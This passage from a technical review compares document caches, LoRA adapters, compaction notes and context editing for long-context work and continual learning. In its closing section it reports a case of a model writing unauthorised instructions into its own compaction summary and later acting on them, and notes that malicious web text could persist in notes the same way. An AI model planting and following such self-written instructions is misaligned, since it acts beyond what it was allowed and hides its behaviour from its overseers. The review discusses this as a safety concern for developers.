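Stored caches and adapters are both quick to load. Rakotonirina and colleagues loaded ten cartridges, with 6,000 entries in total, in 30 to 50 milliseconds on H200 GPUs. They report that prefilling the corresponding 120,000 tokens of text takes 400 to 800 milliseconds. That prefill presumably ran on several GPUs, because its roughly 3 quadrillion multiply-adds would take a single H200 at least six seconds.

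A server could also save the ordinary cache, but that much text takes 17.7 gigabytes, which would take 0.6 to 1 second to load at the same transfer rate. Ten rank-64 adapters would take 2.3 gigabytes, more than the ten cartridges but much less than the ordinary cache. Once loaded, the adapters add nothing for attention to scan.

### When several documents are loaded

In practice, a system is rarely told which document contains the answer. Rakotonirina and colleagues therefore used a search tool to find the most relevant passages, then loaded the stored versions of the documents containing them. To combine documents, they placed cartridges and compacted caches one after another and averaged the adapters' weight changes.

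| Documents | Method | One passage | More passages | No document |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| IT support notes | Cartridges | 70.7 | 70.9 (ten) | 21.1 |
| IT support notes | Attention matching | 65.4 | 26.4 (ten) | 21.1 |
| IT support notes | LoRA | 57.4 | 23.5 (three) | 21.1 |
| Financial reports | LoRA | 34.5 | 4.9 (three) | 2.9 |
| Stories and articles | Cartridges | 72.5 | 74.6 (ten) | 43.6 |
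| Stories and articles | LoRA | 70.8 | 44.2 (ten) | 43.6 |

With three IT support notes or financial reports, the averaged adapters were barely more useful than no document. The decline seems to be slower on stories, but ten story passages came from only about five documents. Raising the adapters' rank did not help.

A single adapter trained on the whole collection scored 40.0 on the IT support notes and 13.0 on the financial reports, which was better than averaging but still far below cartridges.

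### Why merged adapters interfere

Suppose document $i$ has the weight change $\Delta W_i = B_iA_i$. After averaging $N$ adapters, a layer turns the vector $x$ into

$$Wx + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta W_i\,x$$

With three documents, the relevant change has a third of its normal strength, and the two irrelevant changes make up the other two thirds. This mixture is the same for every question.

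Concatenated caches behave differently, because attention decides how much each one contributes. If $M_i(q)$ is the attention mass of document $i$'s cache for the query $q$, and $o_i(q)$ is the output it would give alone, the output of all the caches together is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{M_i(q)}{\sum_j M_j(q)}\;o_i(q)$$

If the relevant cache has a mass of 18 and two others have a mass of 1 each, the relevant one provides 90% of the output. A question about another document can reverse the proportions. *FCPRAG* (2026) makes the same contrast between tokens in the prompt and adapters. A model can give unhelpful tokens little weight, but an adapter with too much weight changes the parameters themselves, causing errors that *FCPRAG* describes as harder to "wash out" through the prompt.

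This only works if irrelevant caches have a low mass. Cartridges trained alone don't meet that condition, which is why those of Hardalov and colleagues failed when loaded together. The caches made by attention matching weren't trained together either, and they also did badly when combined. The experiment therefore shows that caches can be trained to work together, but it doesn't show that adapters can't, because Rakotonirina and colleagues used simple merging and did not train their adapters together.

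Adding the weight changes together instead of averaging them keeps the relevant one at full strength, but also keeps all the others at full strength. *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis* (2026) found that Doc-to-LoRA's adapters recovered much of the in-context accuracy on single documents, but that accuracy collapsed when several adapters were added together.

Merging the two factors of each adapter separately causes another problem, which *Mostly Reading* (2026) points out. The product of the averaged factors is

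$$\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i B_i\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_j A_j\Big)=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i B_iA_i+\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i\neq j}B_iA_j$$

With three documents, each adapter has a ninth of its original strength, and the sum also contains products of one document's factor with another's, which training never produced.

More elaborate merging methods have had mixed results. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried four methods on five retrieved passages, and all scored within about a point of each other. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports larger differences in tests on recent research papers. The best method was TIES, which drops small weight changes and resolves sign conflicts before averaging. It did clearly better than loading only the adapter that a search picked, but only about as well as one adapter trained on all the papers.

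Back and colleagues also tested merging without search errors by combining only adapters for documents the questions were about. Accuracy fell with each adapter added after the first, up to five, so irrelevant documents are only part of the problem. *FedMosaic* (2026) likewise attributes the interference to both irrelevant documents and conflicts between the parameters.

Loading only one adapter avoids the interference but requires choosing the right one. In a test with a 64,000-token phone book, Back and colleagues found that many small adapters worked better than either a single large adapter or placing the phone book in context, as long as the system always loaded the right adapter. When an ordinary text search chose among adapters for research papers, its errors could cancel out this advantage.

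### Damage to unrelated abilities

Training on new material can damage a model's existing abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Rakotonirina and colleagues tested for this by loading the stored documents and giving the model unrelated problems in mathematics, programming, instruction following and general knowledge.

LoRA adapters left performance unchanged at every rank, as did attention matching at every compression level. Cartridges lowered the average by 6%, with a drop of 16 points in programming at high compression. The largest MLP adapters cut the score on school mathematics from about 92 to about 60, and full fine-tuning also severely reduced performance.

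Rakotonirina and colleagues attribute LoRA's resistance to forgetting to its low rank, because MLP adapters with as many parameters did more harm. But *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) describes the reasons for this resistance as poorly understood. Eyuboglu and colleagues had found the opposite order, with an adapter hurting general knowledge more than a cartridge did. Their adapter took up about a gigabyte, more than four times the size of the rank-64 adapter here, and they used a different model.

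A loaded cartridge can greatly reduce a model's abilities. On Gemma-3-12B, cartridges cut the score on school mathematics from 88.7 to 36.1. "Forgetting" is a loose description of this, because the model's weights don't change and its abilities return as soon as the server unloads the cartridge.

*Cartridges++*, from a team at Apple, shows that a loaded cartridge interferes with answers to unrelated questions more than the full document does. When a question had nothing to do with the document, the model sometimes attributed its answer to the document or invented a quotation from it. It also often answered as if the document contained evidence that wasn't there. These errors occur because every conversation used to train the cartridge is about the document, and longer training did not fix them.

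Mixing in general examples, with the model's normal answers as the target, reduced the damage with little loss in performance on questions about the document. A 1% share already helped, and the team chose 5%.

Another remedy is to load the unchanged cartridge only when a question resembles those it was trained on. This check accepted more than 90% of relevant questions and rejected more than 90% of unrelated ones. When the check rejects a relevant question, the model answers without the document, which could be worse than letting the cartridge slightly disturb the answer to an unrelated question.

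### Showing the text to a model that has absorbed it

A user may paste in a document that the model's adapter was already trained on. Back and colleagues got mixed results from combining the two. On questions about stories and articles, Qwen3-8B scored 72.9% with the text in context and 67.5% with both the text and a single adapter trained on it. With three merged adapters, each trained on part of the text, it scored 76.3%.

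*Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an adapter for a document helps as the document's cache entries are progressively deleted. The experiments tested Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B with and without the adapter. On stories, the adapter made no difference or slightly hurt performance while much of the cache remained. With no cache left, it raised word overlap with the reference answers by 13 to 21 points across stories and patient records.

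The adapter usually worked best when the original model processed the document and the adapter was active only while answering. With 0.5–1% of the cache left, using it this way added 7 to 11 points on stories and 13 to 17 on patient records. An adapter may therefore usefully supplement a heavily compressed cache, and a server can keep using caches made by the unmodified model.

In other experiments, showing the text again did more harm. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to behave without a prompt as they would with it. The prompts contained instructions, game hints or advice on solving mathematics problems, rather than documents full of facts. In 8 of 14 setups, showing the prompt again after training made the model worse, which they call context-induced degradation.

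Llama-3.2-3B, for example, initially answered 60.0% of medical questions correctly without a system prompt and 73.2% with it. After training, it scored 74.8% without the prompt but only 65.3% with it, which was lower than its score with the prompt before training. With the prompt, it also got 15.7% of the questions wrong that it had answered correctly without it.

The training target covers only answers given without the prompt, so answers given with the prompt can drift. Wang and colleagues added a second target that keeps the two sets of answers close. This reduced the share of overturned answers in 12 of the 14 setups, including the medical example, where it fell to 1.6%. But in a game where hints still helped after training, the second target lowered the success rate with hints from 86.5% to 70.1%. That is a concern for documents, because an adapter usually stores only part of the text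 and the model would still need the rest.

A model may also ignore edits to a document it has already learned. For example, if it learned that a meeting is on Thursday and the text in its context now says Friday, it may still answer "Thursday". Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call this evidence bypass in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to answer questions about scientific papers, using a larger model's predictions as the target. Each paper stayed in the context throughout, so the aim was to improve how the model read the paper rather than to store it in its weights. They then changed one fact in each paper so that the question had a different answer.

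| | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct on original papers | 49.0% | 52.4% |
| Correct on changed papers | 44.5% | 39.2% |
| Kept the old answer after the change | 20.1% | 35.8% |

The last row counts only questions the model had answered correctly from the original paper. The increase was about 5 points where the model's prior preference for the original answer was weakest and about 20 points where it was strongest. Training on pairs of papers with different answers recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy on changed papers in this setup. Showing the larger model the exact passage with the answer worked better, raising accuracy on changed papers to 52.6%. This kind of training therefore doesn't have to weaken a model's use of evidence.

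These experiments don't measure what happens when a stored document conflicts with a newer version in context, but they give a reason to test this before relying on adapters for documents that change.

### Correcting, deleting and inspecting

Text in the context is the easiest to correct, because the user can edit it. Facts in the weights are harder to replace. When Saka gave a model 100 edited facts, the model recalled 80% of them when they were in the prompt and 30% when they were in the weights.

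*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested repeated corrections using monthly changes to Wikipedia. Each method had to teach Qwen3-8B the changed facts without damaging its knowledge of unchanged ones. Fine-tuning the model towards its own earlier predictions did the most damage, and the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 over three updates. Cartridges preserved knowledge of the unchanged facts well but did no better than the original model on the changed ones.

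A method that rewrites the system prompt scored highest on the changed facts, but it reached only 0.24, and its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, improved slightly on the changed facts without getting worse on the unchanged ones. The methods received different material, with whole articles for the cartridges and questions and answers for the weight updates. The test did not include the simplest option, putting the current article in the context.

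If a document has its own cartridge or adapter, the provider can remove it simply by deleting that file. Tests by Hardalov and colleagues suggest that this works even for cartridges trained together. When the right patient's cartridge was missing and others were loaded, the model answered 27–31% of the questions correctly, less than the 37.5% it scored with no records. The other cartridges had apparently not stored the missing patient's facts.

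When one adapter or one fine-tuned model holds the whole collection, there is no separate file to delete for each document, so the provider would have to train it again without the document. Joint training is therefore the most practical way to use adapters for several documents at once, but also the hardest to reverse.

Caches and weights are both hard to inspect. Anyone can read a prompt, but a cartridge or adapter is a list of numbers, so an auditor has to question the model to find out what the cartridge or adapter contains. A wrong answer doesn't prove that a fact is absent, because the model may hold the fact but fail to retrieve it for that question. Hardalov and colleagues warn that nobody knows how much personal information someone could extract from a trained cartridge, which matters for the patient records they use as an example.

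## Short contexts with written notes, and the case for longer windows

An agent can keep a document as a text file instead of storing it in a cartridge or an adapter, open only the passages it needs, and write itself notes when its context fills up. If this works well enough, a model needs neither a very long window nor weight updates. Belcak and colleagues, who measured the resources that long contexts require, make the boldest case for this approach.

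### Answering one question from four reports

One of their examples comes from AA-LCR, a set of questions about groups of real documents. The question requires ranking industries by consumer-related infringements over three decades, excluding broadcasting. The answer is somewhere in four documents totaling 404,000 characters, or about 100,000 tokens. A model with a long window would receive all four documents together with the question.

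The agent receives only the question and information about the files. It searches for phrases such as "consumer infringements" with grep, a standard command that prints matching lines. Grep searches whole files, but only the matching lines enter the model's context. One match is on line 259 of the second document, so the agent opens only lines 245 to 272. It finds 12 notices and undertakings for airlines, 4 for accommodation, and a broadcasting firm that it has to ignore.

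A question that takes many searches can still fill the context. With text compaction, the software prompts the model at a set length, say 12,000 tokens, to write a note of what it needs to continue. The software then starts a new conversation with only the original task and this note. Here the note might contain the exact question, the counts found so far with their line numbers, and the next search to try.

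Belcak and colleagues found that ordinary summaries make poor notes, because models tend to weight every fact equally and to overemphasise whatever the history repeats. The best notes copied the task almost word for word and recorded what the agent was doing and planned to do next. They also kept the facts, file locations and completion criteria needed for the remaining work.

### Long tasks in 16,000 tokens

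The team tested compaction with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six benchmarks whose tasks take many actions. The table compares the full history with the smallest context limit tried, which was 8,000 tokens for τ²-bench, 12,000 for BFCLv3 and 16,000 for the rest. The scores are percentages:

| Benchmark | Opus 4.5, full history | Opus 4.5, smallest limit | GPT-5.6 Sol, full history | GPT-5.6 Sol, smallest limit |
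|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 70.0 | 68.8 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (software) | 66.3 | 64.3 | 79.3 | 77.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 47.2 | 48.3 | 87.6 | 85.4 |
| FRAMES (research in Wikipedia) | 81.0 | 79.6 | 90.2 | 87.1 |
| BFCLv3 (tool use) | 62.0 | 62.5 | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 79.3 | 78.8 | 73.9 | 73.9 |

Across the limits tried, Opus 4.5 scored between 3.7 points below its full-history result and 5.6 above it. GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 3.3 below to 4.4 above. Many of these differences could be chance, since one task in Terminal-Bench is worth 1.1 points. The loss on FRAMES is probably real, because both models did worse at every limit. FRAMES questions combine facts from up to 15 articles, so losing one fact can make an answer wrong.

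However, most of these tasks never produced a long context. On SWE-bench Verified, the median full-history run reached 32,000 tokens with Opus 4.5 and 18,000 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The results are good evidence that notes can replace a context of 30,000 tokens, but much weaker evidence that they can replace one of a million.

Compaction also requires a capable model. All five smaller open models lost accuracy on SWE-bench Verified at the 16,000-token limit. Four lost 4 to 13 points. Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53.0% to 3.6%, mostly because it wrote so much that it made little progress between compactions.

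At list prices, the same limit cut the cost of running SWE-bench Verified by a quarter for Opus 4.5 but raised it by a fifth for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the latter wrote 70% more output. The team estimated savings of 2.2 to 8.8 times by assuming that providers would charge less for short contexts.

In the most extreme version, the software discards the conversation after every action. The model receives the task and a written description of the current state, takes one action, and updates the description. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.5 scored 70.2% this way and 70.0% with its full history, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.4% this way and 84.4% with its full history. The median peak context was under 10,000 tokens. Belcak and colleagues propose training models to work like this all the time. Such a model would carry a compact state from step to step, as a recurrent layer does, but in words a person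 could read.

### Long documents read in pieces

On seven benchmarks with long inputs, they compared models that received the full text with agents that searched it. These are the results at the smallest limit, which was 48,000 tokens or less on every test:

| Benchmark | Opus 4.5, full text | Opus 4.5, searching | GPT-5.6 Sol, full text | GPT-5.6 Sol, searching |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LongBench v2 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
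| LOONG | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| AA-LCR | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Needle in a Haystack | 60.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
| RULER | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |
| Counting-Stars | 98.5 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| BABILong | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |

The agents did at least as well in 13 of the 14 comparisons, but the largest gains are misleading because Opus 4.5 has a window of 200,000 tokens, and the RULER texts, which have 256,000 or 500,000, don't fit in it. Some of the needle and BABILong texts don't fit either.

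The agents also did more work on each question, and the extra reasoning may account for some of the improvement. On LOONG, which asks about sets of financial reports, legal cases and papers, Opus 4.5 wrote 6.7 million output tokens as an agent and 0.3 million when it answered from the full text. LongBench v2 has documents of up to 2 million words, but its "full text" runs took in only about 35,000 new tokens per question with Opus 4.5 and 18,000 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The models apparently read selectively in these runs too, so the comparison there, which was nearly a tie, mainly tests compaction.

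AA-LCR is more informative because its documents average about 100,000 tokens and fit in both windows. The older Opus 4.5 gained 19 points from searching, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained one. Searching may therefore add little accuracy for a model that already handles long contexts well. It still cut the cost for GPT-5.6 Sol from $37.60 to $11.60 at list prices.

### A sequence of coin tosses

Belcak and colleagues offer a counterexample to their own claim. Suppose an agent has a tool that tosses coins and keeps notes with a maximum length. After enough tosses, the notes can't hold every result, for the same reason that a fixed-size state can't hold an arbitrary text. If the agent later needs the result of toss 4,217, the notes may no longer contain it.

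One way to keep the context short is to save every message to a file and let the agent search it. The complete record grows on disk, but only the information that has to be in the context stays there. The agent looks up the rest when needed.

This works for coin tosses because the agent knows which result it wants. It could count the heads with a small program, without reading the record. Search is less useful when nothing tells the agent what to look for. Suppose a contract defines "delivery" on page 3 and uses the word in a conflicting sense on page 200. A model with the whole contract in context might notice the conflict by itself. An agent with notes would probably notice it only if the definition had seemed worth writing down. Belcak and colleagues accept that a long context may help with some tasks, but say they found none that required it.

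### Letting a model edit its own context

In most agents, the software decides when to compact, and the model then rewrites its whole history at once. Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Context Language Models*, give the model full control. They mirror its context in a file that it can edit with ordinary commands, and every edit changes the context for the next turn. A standard model can only add its output to the existing context $c_t$:

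$$c_{t+1} = c_t \oplus f(c_t)$$

A context language model can produce any new context from the old one:

$$c_{t+1} = f(c_t)$$

Editing the context has an advantage over summarizing it when changes are small. In one test, a user sends moves for a Sudoku puzzle and the model has to keep the board up to date. With summaries, the model must copy out the whole board after each move and sometimes introduces errors, whereas with an editable context it can change one cell. In a longer experiment, a model that supervised other agents kept a scoreboard in its context and edited it 163 times, while the context stayed at 6,000 to 8,000 tokens.

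With a limit of 32,000 tokens, Qwen3.6-27B answered 59.4% of the questions in BrowseComp-Plus, a test of online research. The next best method, which writes summaries as OpenAI's coding agent Codex does, scored about 53% and used more compute. On ten software tasks of up to 12 hours each, the editing model scored 44.6 and used 59% less compute than the summary method, which scored 42.3. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, editing scored 51.0 and summaries scored 42.3.

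Smaller models need training to do this well. Qwen3.5-9B initially scored 28.8% on BrowseComp-Plus with editing and 34.7% with summaries. After reinforcement learning, both methods reached about 42%, and editing used 39% less compute. These experiments compare ways of managing a limited context, so they don't show how the same models would perform with their whole history in a very long window.

Editing the middle of a context invalidates the prompt cache from that point on, and the compute figures include the resulting recomputation. Shao and colleagues also tried keeping the old cache entries for the text after an edit, which cut the server's compute by another 35% without lowering accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus. The retained entries still carry traces of the deleted text. Shao and colleagues suggest these traces can be useful, but they could also do harm, since Zhou and colleagues found that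 such traces interfered with answering questions about facts that had changed.

### Carrying lessons to the next task

In all these tests, the agent knows the task when it writes its notes. An assistant that works for someone for months also has to write notes for tasks it doesn't know about yet.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, test this with sequences of related problems in six fields. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats. It can save queries by remembering what it has worked out. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of that knowledge becomes wrong. The benchmark measures how much of the possible improvement comes from experience:

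$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score with experience} - \text{score without}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score without}}$$

| Model | Gain with full history | Gain with a notepad |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |

Keeping the full history worked better for two of the three models, although the margins of error are 3 to 9 points. Other ways of shortening the history did better than the notepad. Claude Code, which compacts the history automatically, reached 23.9% with Sonnet 4.6, and a system that retrieves stored memories reached 20.2% with GPT-5.4. So the results are stronger evidence against simple notepads than against short contexts in general.

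The best system achieved only a quarter of the possible gain. Agents often stuck to a mistaken early belief after feedback had contradicted it, and a longer window might not fix that. Asawa and colleagues did not test weight updates. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) applies the same kind of test to sequences of machine-learning research projects.

### Whether windows could hold months of work

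Epoch AI, a research group, argues that a model with a long enough window could learn on the job by keeping its experience in context. It estimates that a screen recording takes about 500 tokens per second, at two images per second and 250 tokens per image. At that rate, a million tokens cover about half an hour, and 10 billion cover eight months of uninterrupted recording, or nearly 700 eight-hour days. Text and speech take far fewer tokens, and Epoch AI estimates that 40 million could hold several months of work recorded as text and speech.

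It also reports that windows have been growing 30-fold per year, but 2026 models don't follow that trend. Epoch AI's starting point was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model with a million-token window, so another year of such growth would have produced windows of 30 million tokens. The largest of the eight windows that Belcak and colleagues list is GPT-5.6 Sol's, at 1.05 million. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google released in September 2026, accepts a million, and five of the others accept between 200,000 and 262,000. Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted about 2 million, according to Transformer's news article *Teaching AI to learn*.

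Cost is one reason for the standstill. Epoch AI notes that Google had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window but did not release it because it was too expensive to run. Caches have since become smaller, and a window holding months of text and speech now looks affordable. At DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 890 bytes per token, the 40 million tokens required would take 36 gigabytes, which fits on a single GPU. A window holding months of video still looks too expensive, because 10 billion tokens would take 8.9 terabytes, or the memory of about 111 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, for one user.

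Storing the tokens doesn't ensure that the model can use them. Epoch AI points to a simulated vending-machine business in which models sometimes lost track of what they were doing, and lost large sums of money, well before their context windows were full. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls longer contexts an engineering problem. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that quality may decline because models are trained on shorter contexts than they later have to handle.

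### Whether lasting learning requires new weights

An agent could also accumulate experience in an ordinary window by keeping a short list of lessons there and detailed documentation on disk. If it reserves half of a million-token window for lessons and adds 10,000 tokens a day, the space lasts 50 days, or longer if it merges or deletes old entries. A newer model can also use the notes, whereas an adapter fits only the model it was made for.

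Such notes are hard to write because the model has to judge what a fresh copy of itself would not already know, but developers can train this skill directly by rewarding notes that improve later attempts. Transformer reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning, without a special method.

The opposing view is that notes store information, while expertise also includes new ways of thinking. A beginner who had all the notebooks of someone with 20 years in a field still could not do everything that person can. AlphaZero became strong at board games because its weights changed over a huge number of games against itself. A network with fixed weights can only apply the abilities it already has to what is in its context. Training a network to imitate someone who is learning doesn't solve this, because the network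 would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight updates without making any.

Developers release model versions with new weights every few months, but these updates cover general skills, not what a model has learned about one company. Agents with fixed weights can still discover new things if they record their attempts. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly revised its context while looking for the best way to pack 26 circles. It reached a total radius of 2.618, compared with 2.541 for a specialised evolutionary search program. This is real progress by trial and error, but the run lasted at most five hours, so it doesn't show what would happen over years.

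Patel and Amodei disagree about how much of a job can be written down. Patel's human video editors learn his taste and his audience over many months, and he has found no comparable way to help a model improve. Amodei replied that users of coding agents rarely complain that the model is new to their codebase. Patel suggested that programming is unusual because the codebase serves as a written memory. Amodei took this as support for his view, arguing that a model that reads the codebase learns in its context what a new employee takes six months to learn. If other jobs depend on knowledge that people can't easily put into words, notes will help less there.

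Weight updates also face a shortage of training data. One person's working day provides little data, and the fine-tuning experiments on patterns and skills often needed hundreds of examples. The web pages and books used to train TTT-E2E rarely show someone failing at a task, getting feedback and improving.

### What laboratories have said and shipped

Researchers at the leading laboratories disagree about how hard continual learning will be to solve. Ilya Sutskever, the head of Safe Superintelligence, agrees with Patel that the lack of it is a major bottleneck, while Anthropic's Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Amodei told Patel that existing methods might be enough for most purposes, and that there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two.

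EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) describes a record of a May investor meeting in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, makes continual learning central to the company's research. DeepSeek has not confirmed the record. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable".

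Google has published Nested Learning, a design in which some layers update quickly to take in new information while others change slowly to preserve old knowledge. Its test model, HOPE, has at most 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less".

The products rely mainly on text. Codex, Claude Code and the coding tool Cursor compact long histories automatically, and Cursor has trained its own model to work well after compaction. Claude's memory of past conversations is also a separate store of text that the model can consult. Google lets customers adapt Gemini's weights with LoRA, but this is a separate training step, so the model doesn't learn during use.

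### Testing a model that keeps changing

Frozen weights have an advantage for safety because people use the same model that the developer tested. Stephanie Chan warned in an ICML 2026 talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single, unchanging model. The computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that learns after its release. If each user's copy learned separately, a developer would have to monitor every copy or limit what the updates could change.

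Chan's talk also presented evidence that context and weight updates can work together. When a model can infer its task from context, training can change the weights more selectively, which may reduce forgetting.

Written notes can also change how a model behaves, so they don't avoid the safety problem entirely. Shao and colleagues cite a September 2026 report from OpenAI in which a model wrote unauthorised instructions into its compaction summary and later acted on them. Malicious text from a web page could persist the same way. But a developer can search notes for such instructions and delete them, which is much harder with an adapter.
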